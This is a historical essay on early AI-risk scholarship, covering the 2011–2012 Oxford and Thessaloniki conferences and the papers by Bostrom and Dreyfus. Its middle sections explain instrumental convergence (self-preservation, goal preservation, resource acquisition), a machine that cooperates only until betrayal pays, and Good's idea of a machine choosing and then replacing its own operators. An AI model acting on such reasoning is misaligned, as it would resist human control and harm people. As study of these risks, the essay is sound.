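# AGI-Impacts 2012, the Philosophy and Theory of AI conferences and the 2014 journal issue on the risks of general AI

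## Who was discussing machine superintelligence before 2011, and where

AGI-Impacts, a conference on the dangers of machines more capable than people, met at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012 under the title "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Its academic organisers were Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed. In 2014 Müller edited a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* from the conference papers. He had also founded the Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence (PT-AI) conference series, which met in Thessaloniki in 2011 and in Oxford in 2013 and led to another journal issue and two books. Through AGI-Impacts and PT-AI, Müller, Bostrom and their colleagues tried to give philosophers and the builders of general AI a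 shared academic venue for discussing risk.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, rather than a single task such as chess. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither existed in 2011, and few people discussed them seriously. Those who did came from academic philosophy, a small movement of researchers who wanted to build AGI, and two institutes, FHI in Oxford and the Singularity Institute in California, whose staff asked what would happen if those researchers succeeded.

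### The philosophers and the builders

Philosophers of AI had long debated whether a machine could think. John Searle (1980) imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. The man could give answers that pass for a native speaker's without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the mid-1960s, argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a feel for situations that nobody can write out as rules, so rule-based programs would fall well short of it. Both were still influential when AGI-Impacts met. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial to the special issue, Müller (2014) counted them among the classical critics whose arguments indicate which directions AI is unlikely to take.

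The artificial general intelligence (AGI) community wanted AI to return to its original aim of building "thinking machines". According to the organisers of its 2012 conference, in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, the field had found that task too hard and turned for some decades to "narrow AI", meaning systems for specific and highly constrained tasks. Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that the computer scientist Pei Wang has kept up to date, traces the community to a book of the same name, which Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling in 2001 and published in 2006. About 40 researchers met for a first workshop that year. Because mainstream AI did not share their outlook, AGI researchers started a conference in 2008, first held in Memphis, and a journal in 2009.

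In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel use "AGI" for research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. AGI researchers disagreed about what they were building. Some projects copied the structure of the brain, others copied human behaviour, and others started from a mathematical principle of rationality. The researchers agreed more about danger. According to Wang, most believe that progress in their field will benefit the human species rather than destroy it, and he adds that the open problems of safety are a reason to speed up the research.

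### FHI and the Singularity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, whose gift to Oxford also created what is now the Oxford Martin School. The fullest account of FHI is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), though Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement, funded by the European Union. They also studied existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, and AI was one of these. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on all of these risks, but the chapter on AI soon grew too long and became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Sandberg, AI became a primary research topic at FHI in January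 2011.

The Singularity Institute was older and operated outside the universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff wrote that it had argued since its founding that self-improving AI was an existential risk. The present website of MIRI, as the institute was later renamed, gives the original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The website's account is more believable because it is less flattering to the institute, though the change of mind must have come early, since Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* dates from 2001. By its own account, the institute spent its first twelve years mostly building a movement through a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, and the web forum LessWrong.

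In December 2012, the month of AGI-Impacts, the Singularity Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to give up its own name so that the public would not confuse the two. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name it chose after much discussion and market research (MIRI, 2013). Müller mentioned the new name while observing that academics no longer took the word "singularity" seriously, but the institute itself gave a commercial reason for the change.

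### Good's last invention

Both institutes worked from an argument older than either of them. Its best-known statement is a passage of a few lines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the paper is about how the brain works and how vast artificial neural circuits might imitate it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough" to tell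 people how to keep it under control.

Written out in steps, the argument for risk that later authors built on this passage runs as follows:

1. The human level of intelligence is not a ceiling. Research on general AI may therefore one day produce a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is one of those tasks. A machine that does it better than people can design its own successor, and the successor can do the same. This is the intelligence explosion: the hypothesised process in which machines that improve machines quickly leave human ability behind.
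3. From then on the future depends on what the most capable machines aim at, because people can no longer outwit or overrule them.
4. If those aims do not suit people, humanity may die out or lose control of its future for good. The risk is existential.

The last two steps are little more than a proviso in Good's passage. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This criticism is fair to the 1965 paper but less fair to Good, who discussed the dangers elsewhere. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by the Singularity Institute's director, Muehlhauser (2012), quotes Good writing in 1959 that the explosion could end in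 a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 Good had also considered switching the machine off. He wrote that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

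Later authors usually express that motivation as a utility function, a rule U that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent tries to make this number as high as possible. Under uncertainty, it picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to the outcome. Whatever U leaves out has no weight in the choice, so a machine could do great harm without hating anybody. The Singularity Institute told its supporters that advanced AI might displace human civilisation as a side effect of using resources that people need to live, such as carbon, oxygen or physical space. Bostrom soon named the two premises of this argument. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, and instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final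 goals will seek similar means.

Dreyfus's objection to AI is a stronger challenge to the argument for risk than Searle's. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) held that arguments like these are directed at claims that don't have to be true for AI to be built. They wrote that a machine can reshape the world according to its preferences without being conscious, and that chess programs already pursue goals in this way. This reply works against Searle, because the man in his Chinese room behaves just as a Chinese speaker would, and the argument for risk concerns only behaviour. Dreyfus is harder to dismiss because he doubted that machines could match human performance, which is the first step in the argument.

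The speed of the explosion is also open to dispute. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that thinking cannot speed up much research, because processes such as cell metabolism and human ageing take time to study. According to the Singularity Institute's newsletter, the institute's Michael Anissimov answered that a smarter intelligence would have better insight, break problems into parts and run experiments in parallel on a massive scale. Parallel experiments shorten a search but not a single slow process. Kelly's point is therefore a stronger objection to machines quickly mastering biology than to machines quickly writing better software, and the explosion requires only the latter.

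Müller thought a 3 per cent probability was enough to make the scenario worth studying, since anyone who learned that a plane had a 3 per cent chance of crashing would get off. The comparison makes his argument look a little stronger than it is, because airlines keep records of crashes and nobody has a record from which to estimate the odds of an intelligence explosion. But Müller was asking only for research, which costs far less than measures against an established danger.

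### The Oxford programme

In 2011 FHI got the money to hire people for this work when the Oxford Martin School set up a Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, with Bostrom as director, to study the long-term course of technologies that might transform society. According to Sandberg, the School provided £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 and a private donor gave another £225,000. The grant ran out in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. Machine superintelligence was one of several subjects the programme studied. Its most cited paper, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, was about employment and is the source of the claim that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation.

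The job advertisements suggest the mix of disciplines Bostrom wanted. An early one, *Future of Humanity Institute hiring postdocs from philosophy*, offered one fellowship in philosophy and another in computer science, cognitive science or mathematics. In January 2012 the programme's project manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2012), advertised a three-year fellowship on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". It was named after the investor Alexander Tamas and paid between £29,099 and £39,107 a year. The holder would work on the impacts, risks and foundations of machine intelligence rather than develop a specific application. Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired in 2012, held this fellowship. FHI had hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011, also for technical work on AI safety.

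Müller also came to Oxford because of the programme. He held a post at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki as well. Unlike most of his new colleagues, he was established in the philosophy of AI, where people still argued over Dreyfus and Searle. Sandberg gives him much of the credit for the success of FHI's AI conferences.

### Reports, mailing lists and workshops

In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and he hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards. Forty years after his call there was a good deal of discussion, but most of it took place where university philosophers and computer scientists would not come across it.

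Some of the discussion appeared in FHI's own technical reports. A list of these on LessWrong includes a survey of expert opinion on global catastrophic risks (2008), a 130-page roadmap for running a software copy of a brain (2008), and Armstrong's "Utility Indifference" (2010), a five-page report on how to adjust an AI's utility function so that the AI is indifferent to whether a chosen event happens. Anyone could cite these reports, but FHI both published them and employed their authors. Yudkowsky's best-known early paper on AI risk came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom co-edited.

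Much more discussion took place on mailing lists and forums. The Extropians list, which began in 1991, carried hundreds of discussions in which, according to Muehlhauser, people first proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in print. FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in November 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it. By the end of 2012 the Singularity Institute could point to more than 30 research papers of its own and a list of over 50 pieces of original research on LessWrong, in fields including decision theory and mathematical logic.

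AGI builders and the people who worried about them did meet in these places. Goertzel posted the call for papers for the first AGI conference to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence, and said he hoped to see many of its members in Memphis. A workshop on the ethical and futurological implications of AGI followed the conference. Its organisers complained on the AGI-08 workshop page that discussions of the subject elsewhere were not always well informed about the science. Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" there, an early statement of the idea behind instrumental convergence, and Hugo de Garis spoke on "The Artilect War". A year later, Selmer Bringsjord spoke on "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All", according to the AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule*. The papers from such workshops went into the AGI community's own proceedings or sometimes its own journal,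 and mainstream AI researchers had little reason to read either.

FHI's staff could generally get published, and they produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but some of these were on less relevant subjects that they took on to satisfy grants. Sandberg recalls that in the lean early years they felt strongly constrained to write papers that were "academically legible", and that outside faculty members on appointment panels limited whom FHI could hire. AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. A refereed special issue of an established AI journal offered FHI's staff a way to get academic credit for writing about the subject they cared most about. It also offered some protection against the subject's reputation. Müller blamed the talk of a "singularity" for amateurism and vitriolic exchanges, even in respectable publications. He named one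 notable exception, a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and the debate that followed it.

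## The 2011 meetings in Oxford and Thessaloniki, and the papers by Bostrom and Dreyfus

Two conferences in 2011 brought together philosophers and people building AI. FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in January, and Müller held the first PT-AI conference in Thessaloniki in October. Bostrom gave a talk called "Superintelligence: The Control Problem" at both. Müller then edited a journal issue of papers from the Thessaloniki conference. In it, Bostrom's paper on the goals of intelligent machines comes directly before one by Dreyfus, who saw no reason to think anyone was on the way to building such machines.

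### The Winter Intelligence Conference

The Winter Intelligence Conference ran from 14 to 17 January 2011, and about half of it had little to do with superintelligent machines. On Friday, according to the programme of the Future of Humanity Institute (2011), philosophers discussed Tim Bayne's book *The Unity of Consciousness*. Saturday was about kinds of intelligence that the debate over IQ leaves out, such as those of groups, animals and machines. The philosopher Bryce Huebner argued that a group can be intelligent if it has the right internal organisation. The economist Garett Jones spoke on why a high IQ seems to benefit a person's society more than the person. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the only AI researcher to speak that day, presented a "formal theory of fun".

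The Sunday programme, "The Future of Machine Intelligence", had seven speakers. In the morning, Matthew Blaschko and Benjamin Kuipers described the state of machine vision and learning. Moshe Looks of Google then suggested that "big data" might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence very unlike the traditional picture of AI. After lunch, Bostrom spoke on the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent machine from acting against people's interests. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist at University College London who had recently co-founded DeepMind, followed with "Combining Systems Neuroscience and Machine Learning to Build AGI". Randal Koene spoke about moving minds to other hardware, and Yudkowsky gave the last talk, "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple".

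On Monday, participants in the "Workshop on Intelligence Explosion" discussed a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in four sessions called "Leadup", "Powers", "Dynamics" and "Default Outcomes". They had to read about 125 pages of the manuscript beforehand, and the workshop filled up before the conference began. The phrase "default outcome" reappears in the published book, in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" FHI later expected to hold a Winter Intelligence Conference every two years, according to a staff comment under the LessWrong post *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. The second one, in December 2012, included AGI-Impacts.

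### What the participants expected

On the Sunday the organisers handed out a questionnaire about human-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a machine that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 per cent. The main question was by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

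| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer other than "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50 per cent | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90 per cent | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two respondents thought that it would never happen, and three put the eventual probability somewhere between 50 and 90 per cent. (The website AI Impacts, in its page *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, gives 2015 as the lower quartile for a 10 per cent chance, but in the original report 2015 is the earliest answer.)

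The respondents thought that industry, academia and the military or government were most likely to build human-level AI. Eight expected it to be very close to a copied brain, twelve expected a design inspired by the brain, and twelve expected something wholly artificial. When asked what milestone would mean human-level AI was less than five years away, people suggested a monkey's brain running as software, an AI as good as a human AI researcher, and a victory in an Oxford Union-style debate. One respondent thought such a milestone had already been reached, because otherwise nobody would have funded the conference.

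Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants to give a probability to each of five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and most of the probability went to the two extremes. Many individuals gave a high probability to both, so the result did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists. Good had also allowed for both extremes in 1959.

These results are not good evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. People who attend a conference on the future of machine intelligence are more likely than others to believe in its prospects, and AI Impacts concluded that they probably expect AI sooner than comparable experts would. Respondents rated how much they had already thought about the subject at 3.75 on average, where 5 meant it was a major research focus. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that some respondents had come in groups and presumably shared opinions, and they advised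 readers to treat the results with great caution. Sandberg wrote on his blog, in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular", though he noticed that people who answer such surveys seem to think alike.

The nearest comparison was a survey at the AGI community's own 2009 conference. Its median dates for a 50 per cent chance were 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for work worthy of a Nobel prize. For a 90 per cent chance they were 2075 and 2100. The Oxford group's median dates were a little later for a 50 per cent chance and much later for a 90 per cent chance. Only one of the Oxford questions could be checked soon. The median respondent gave IBM's Watson a 64.5 per cent chance of beating the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, and Watson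 won.

### PT-AI in Thessaloniki

Müller wanted the PT-AI conference of 3 and 4 October 2011 to set the agenda for the whole philosophy of AI, in which superintelligence was a minor topic. On the conference's home page, PT-AI (2011), he wrote that the old debates had been about whether machines can think or can do some particular thing. He thought it was time for a fresh look, which had to "centrally involve AI researchers". In keeping with that aim, the sponsors included the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the European coordinating committee for AI, and the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. Money came from EUCog, a European research network that Müller coordinated, and from Bostrom's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology at Oxford.

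The organisers chose the 52 speakers by double-blind review, and a third of the participants came from outside Europe. Dreyfus opened the conference with a keynote called "Are we there yet? And is it what we expected?" The other keynote speakers were Rolf Pfeifer, who builds robots, and James Moor, who works on computer ethics. PT-AI's *Program* (2011) lists only five talks about superintelligence, its dangers or the copying of brains. Bostrom and his FHI colleagues Sandberg and Armstrong gave one each, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave two. Bostrom spoke on the second afternoon, at the same time as Matthias Scheutz, who discussed whether and when people should say that a robot has a mind. Most of the other talks were about bodies, meaning, consciousness and the nature of computation.

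In *Report for "The Reasoner"*, written for a philosophy newsletter, Müller (2011) organised what he had heard around two fallacies. Dreyfus had warned against concluding from a successful first step in AI that all the remaining steps are feasible. In the closing keynote, Moor had warned against the opposite error in ethics, refusing to take a first step towards ethical robots because nobody knows whether fully responsible machines will ever exist. Müller then divided the field into two camps. The first holds that intelligence requires certain mental properties, asks whether artificial systems could have them, and sees AI and cognitive science as two parts of the same project. The second tries to make machines behave more intelligently without aiming at mental properties. Most of the discussion in Thessaloniki belonged to the first camp. Müller put Bostrom in the second, which he said was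 dominant at technical AI meetings.

Müller also noticed a "move towards respectability" for discussion of the singularity, and named Dreyfus, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yampolskiy as examples. In his introduction to the journal issue, written a few months later, Müller (2012) went further and called machines surpassing human intelligence a "now acceptable notion". He was not a neutral witness, since he had organised the conference, he held a fellowship at Oxford, one of his sponsors was Bostrom's programme, and Bostrom sat on the programme committee. Better evidence is that reviewers accepted talks by Sandberg, Armstrong and Yampolskiy without knowing who had written them. But the word "singularity" did not become respectable along with the subject, as Müller's later remark about it shows.

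The publications followed in 2012. Müller had planned a double issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* for the invited speakers. The issue that appeared in May contained papers by five of the thirteen, Bostrom and Dreyfus among them. The other speakers' papers went into a Springer book, Müller (2012), *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, with 30 chapters that referees had read once as long abstracts and again as full papers. Four of the chapters came from the people working on superintelligence:

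- Armstrong's "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI" is about the dangers of a very intelligent machine that only answers questions, and how people might reduce them.
- Sandberg's "Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation" sets out what would have to be true of brains, scanners and computers for a software copy of a particular brain to work.
- Yampolskiy's "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?" is a review of proposals for dealing with the fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.
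- Yampolskiy's other chapter, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", has the subtitle "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", and in it he wants research on safety to take the place of attempts to give machines moral judgement.

The participants had one more use. Müller and Bostrom later included them among the groups they polled about the future of AI.

### Bostrom on intelligence and goals

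Instead of his talk, Bostrom published a paper in the journal about what an intelligent machine would want, the part of the argument for risk that Good had left as a proviso. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) begins by warning against picturing machines as people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but among all possible minds they are close neighbours, with nearly identical brains. Even an alien would have evolved, so one could guess that it cares about food, injury or its offspring. A machine need not care about any of these. Its only final goal, meaning what it wants for its own sake, might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

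Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence in this sense with more or less any final goal. This is plausible because an agent with a utility function U uses its intelligence to think of possible actions, estimate how likely each outcome is and find the action that scores highest, while U itself is given. If somebody replaces a U that counts healthy people with one that counts paperclips, the agent still needs much the same skills.

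Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out what is right and then do it. Bostrom's simplest answer drew on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anybody to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still want only paperclips. Because Hume's view is controversial, Bostrom also gave three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. Or it might work so differently from people that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

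Bostrom dealt with reason in a similar way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at planning for what he wants. He added that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

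Bostrom's narrow definition makes the thesis hard to refute. It also means a philosopher can accept the thesis and still believe that a fully rational being would be good. In a footnote, Bostrom conceded that the thesis is only about what is logically possible, and that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

An argument about danger also needs some idea of which goals are likely. Bostrom thought that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values. That is reasonable as far as it goes, since a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines and nobody can do the same for human welfare. But builders do not choose goals only because they are easy to write down. The likely goals of a real machine depend on how people make it and what they want it for, and logical possibility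 settles neither. (In the 2014 special issue, András Kornai went further and argued against orthogonality itself.)

### The means that many goals share

Bostrom saw three ways to predict what a machine would do, even if it could have almost any goal. People might know what goal the designers had successfully built in. If the machine was a copy of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives. Finally, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, an intelligent agent will probably pursue certain means whatever its final goal is, because they are useful for nearly every end.

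Omohundro called such means "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an inner urge. Bostrom observed that filling in a tax return helps most people achieve most of their aims, but nobody has a drive to do it. His own list has five items, and he gave exceptions to all of them.

| Means | Why it serves most final goals | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working for a goal that lies in the future | A program that can copy itself may not care about any particular copy |
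| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with the same goals will pursue them | It may change its goals to make a promise believable, to suit other agents' wishes, because it wants to be a certain kind of agent, or to save storage |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | Knowledge costs time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may need little of it |
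| Better technology | Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values | Developing and learning to use the tools may cost more than it brings |
| Acquiring resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold the resources, or the agent may lack cheap ways to get and use them |

Bostrom argued at greatest length for the item about resources, because it carries most of the danger. People seek wealth beyond their needs partly for status, but he thought that even a machine without rivals would keep acquiring resources. A superintelligence with no serious opponents, which he called a singleton, would eventually be able to build self-copying space probes, and launching one successful probe would be enough to start colonising a large part of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to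 build defences for it, or computers to work out how best to run it.

A modest goal would not necessarily keep a machine from acquiring ever more resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and let *p*ₙ be its confidence, after *n* inspections, that it has succeeded. If success is worth 1 to the machine and failure 0, its expected utility is *p*ₙ. Another inspection may reveal a fault that it can repair, so *p*ₙ₊₁ is slightly higher than *p*ₙ. Because *p*ₙ never quite reaches 1, the machine goes on inspecting forever and may acquire more equipment to do so. This conclusion depends on a condition that Bostrom stated, that using extra resources takes away nothing the machine values. If each inspection lowered its utility by *c*, the machine would stop as soon as *p*ₙ₊₁ − *p*ₙ fell below *c*.

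By Bostrom's reckoning, impatience would not stop the machine from launching probes either. Suppose that it discounts the future at a rate *r*, so that a gain *g* at time *t* is worth *g*e^(−*rt*) today. Launching one more probe at that time uses resources worth *k*, or *k*e^(−*rt*) today. The discount factor cancels out, so apart from a constant factor for the wait between launch and arrival, the probe is worth launching whenever *g* is greater than *k*, however distant *t* is.

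### The step to danger

In his conclusion, Bostrom argued from orthogonality that we cannot assume a superintelligence will be benevolent, curious or uninterested in possessions, and from convergence that we cannot assume one with a harmless goal will be harmless. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself and its goal. He added in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

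Good behaviour from such a machine would not be very reassuring either. It might cooperate with people for as long as this was the best way to get more digits, but once it expected to get more by destroying the human species, its conduct would "instantly take a sinister turn". This is probably the paper's most important point for anyone who hopes to test a machine before trusting it, since a machine that cooperates for its own purposes may behave like one that cares about people until the situation changes.

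The argument is valid only for agents that have final goals reaching into the future, pursue them consistently and are powerful enough to win. Claudius Gros, another speaker in Thessaloniki, doubted that an advanced intelligence would be like this. In his abstract in PT-AI's programme he wrote that maximising a utility function works well for limited tasks such as chess, but he doubted that anyone could write down an overall utility function for a universal intelligence, or that it could calculate in real time what the function required. Humans manage with emotions, which steer what they learn and decide, and Gros thought that advanced machines would probably need synthetic emotions too. If he was right, a machine's aims might shift with its moods, and it would have less reason to guard its present goals. That weakens Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity, but it does not make the machine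 safe, because an emotional agent can also want to survive and to own things, as people do.

Bostrom's other weak point, which he acknowledged, is the assumption of overwhelming power. Agents that lack cheap technology may gain nothing from expansion, and among several superintelligences of similar strength, strategy becomes complicated "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The prediction of unlimited expansion is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence without rivals, and whether one would ever exist depends on how fast an intelligence explosion runs. Bostrom did not argue that point in the paper but was working on it in his book.

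### Dreyfus on first steps

Dreyfus called his paper "A History of First Step Fallacies". The name comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and become sceptical of it. Bar-Hillel thought that optimism about AI rested on a mistake. People achieve something limited, assume it is the first step of a successful journey, and so take it as a sign that they will arrive. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and concluding that if you keep going you will reach the sky.

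Dreyfus thought the early steps had led nowhere because AI researchers in the 1960s had, without realising it, turned rationalist philosophy into a research programme. They were looking for the features, rules and representations from which rationalists believed the mind builds its knowledge of the world, and in his opinion this condemned the enterprise to failure. He cited, among others, Newell and Simon's predictions of 1958, Feigenbaum's book on Japan's "fifth generation" computers, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense as a vast database, and Rodney Brooks's plan to progress from robot insects to humanoid robots. He ended with the singularity, where he saw religion and technology converging. He thought hard-headed materialists were desperate to escape death by turning themselves into information, and would do better to face up to their "embodied finitude" and perhaps enjoy it.

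The argument about first steps depends on how strongly an early success supports the hypothesis that a line of research leads to general intelligence. Call the hypothesis L and the success S. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on L after the success are the odds before it multiplied by P(S | L) / P(S | not L). A person can climb a hill just as easily whether or not hills reach the sky, so for the hill this ratio is 1 and the climb is no evidence either way. Dreyfus was in effect claiming that the ratio is close to 1 for AI as well. This was fair for many demonstrations with toy problems, which a dead-end method could solve as well as a promising one, but it is too strong as a general rule. When a method keeps succeeding at varied tasks that it would probably fail if it were a dead end, each success raises the odds.

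Dreyfus concluded that there was no reason to think that AI was making progress or was even possible. This conclusion leaves open whether AI will succeed. His critics had long found fallacies in his own work. Papert (1968) subtitled his reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, "A Budget of Fallacies".

The strength of the charge against belief in an intelligence explosion depends on how people argue for it. Both Bostrom and Dreyfus cite Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, which begins from Good's passage. Chalmers reasoned that there will be AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI far more intelligent still, all "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published a sceptic's account of a talk in which Chalmers made this argument. When the sceptic questioned him about extrapolating, Chalmers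 denied having used the word, though several colleagues in the audience remembered it. If the belief that AI is coming rests on extrapolating from past successes, Dreyfus has a strong objection. His point can also apply to later stages. A machine that designs a slightly better machine has taken a first step, but that does not mean that its successors will keep finding improvements of the same size.

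Sandberg's work on copying brains fares better because it does not take the last step for granted. In his Thessaloniki abstract, he argued that whole brain emulation has the advantage of a well-defined goal, whereas many other approaches to AI lack a clear measure of how far off success is. The lack of such a measure is what worried Dreyfus. Sandberg also wrote that emulation can work only if the brain has some level of detail below which smaller events average out, since otherwise no copy with limited resolution would work. He warned that extrapolations of technology and neuroscience are untrustworthy.

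### Whether the papers answer each other

The two papers mostly do not address each other. Neither Bostrom nor Dreyfus lists the other in his references, although the programme gave them two days at the same conference and a separate symposium for invited speakers afterwards. Both could be right, because Bostrom asked what a superintelligence would do if one existed, without giving a date or arguing that one was coming, while Dreyfus asked whether there was any reason to expect one.

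The talk of a yearning for immortality in the last part of Dreyfus's paper fits Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and best-known prophet of the singularity. Dreyfus cites a magazine article about the pills Kurzweil was taking to live to see it. But the point does not apply to Bostrom, who was describing a machine that might kill everyone. In any case, people's reasons for wanting something to be true have no bearing on whether it is true.

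Bostrom and Dreyfus do disagree on one point, though neither pointed it out. Bostrom's two axes assume that a machine can have any degree of intelligence without caring about anything in particular. Dreyfus had spent decades denying this about human intelligence. In an earlier article that he cites, on why attempts to build AI on Heidegger's philosophy had failed, he argued that people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a culture, and that a machine would have to be very much like a human in these respects to match them. Müller had dedicated the conference to the memory of John Haugeland, who once wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, a machine with human-level intelligence could not have just any goal, because it would first need something like human concerns to be intelligent in the human way. If that is true,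 the orthogonality thesis fails for the machines that Bostrom was worried about.

Bostrom could have replied that his argument required only skill at prediction and planning, which a machine might acquire in some inhuman way. He had also allowed that goals may have to be integrated with an agent's decision-making before the agent can be said to have them, so he was not claiming that any goal can be attached to any program. And a machine with a body, needs and a fear of death would be no safer than one without them.

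The question is partly empirical. In an earlier joint essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had distinguished two schools of AI. One used logic and symbols and, in their view, continued the tradition of rationalist philosophy. The other used statistics and was modeled on the brain. Hubert Dreyfus's 2012 paper opens by criticizing the logical school. In the autumn after it appeared, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most progress in AI since then has come from the statistical school. Programs trained largely on text, without bodies or needs, now hold conversations and solve difficult problems in mathematics. This counts against the claim that general competence requires a human way of life. A follower of Dreyfus can still answer that the programs learned from text written by people with bodies, and absorbed human concerns from it.

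## AGI-Impacts in Oxford, December 2012: call, selection, talks and prize

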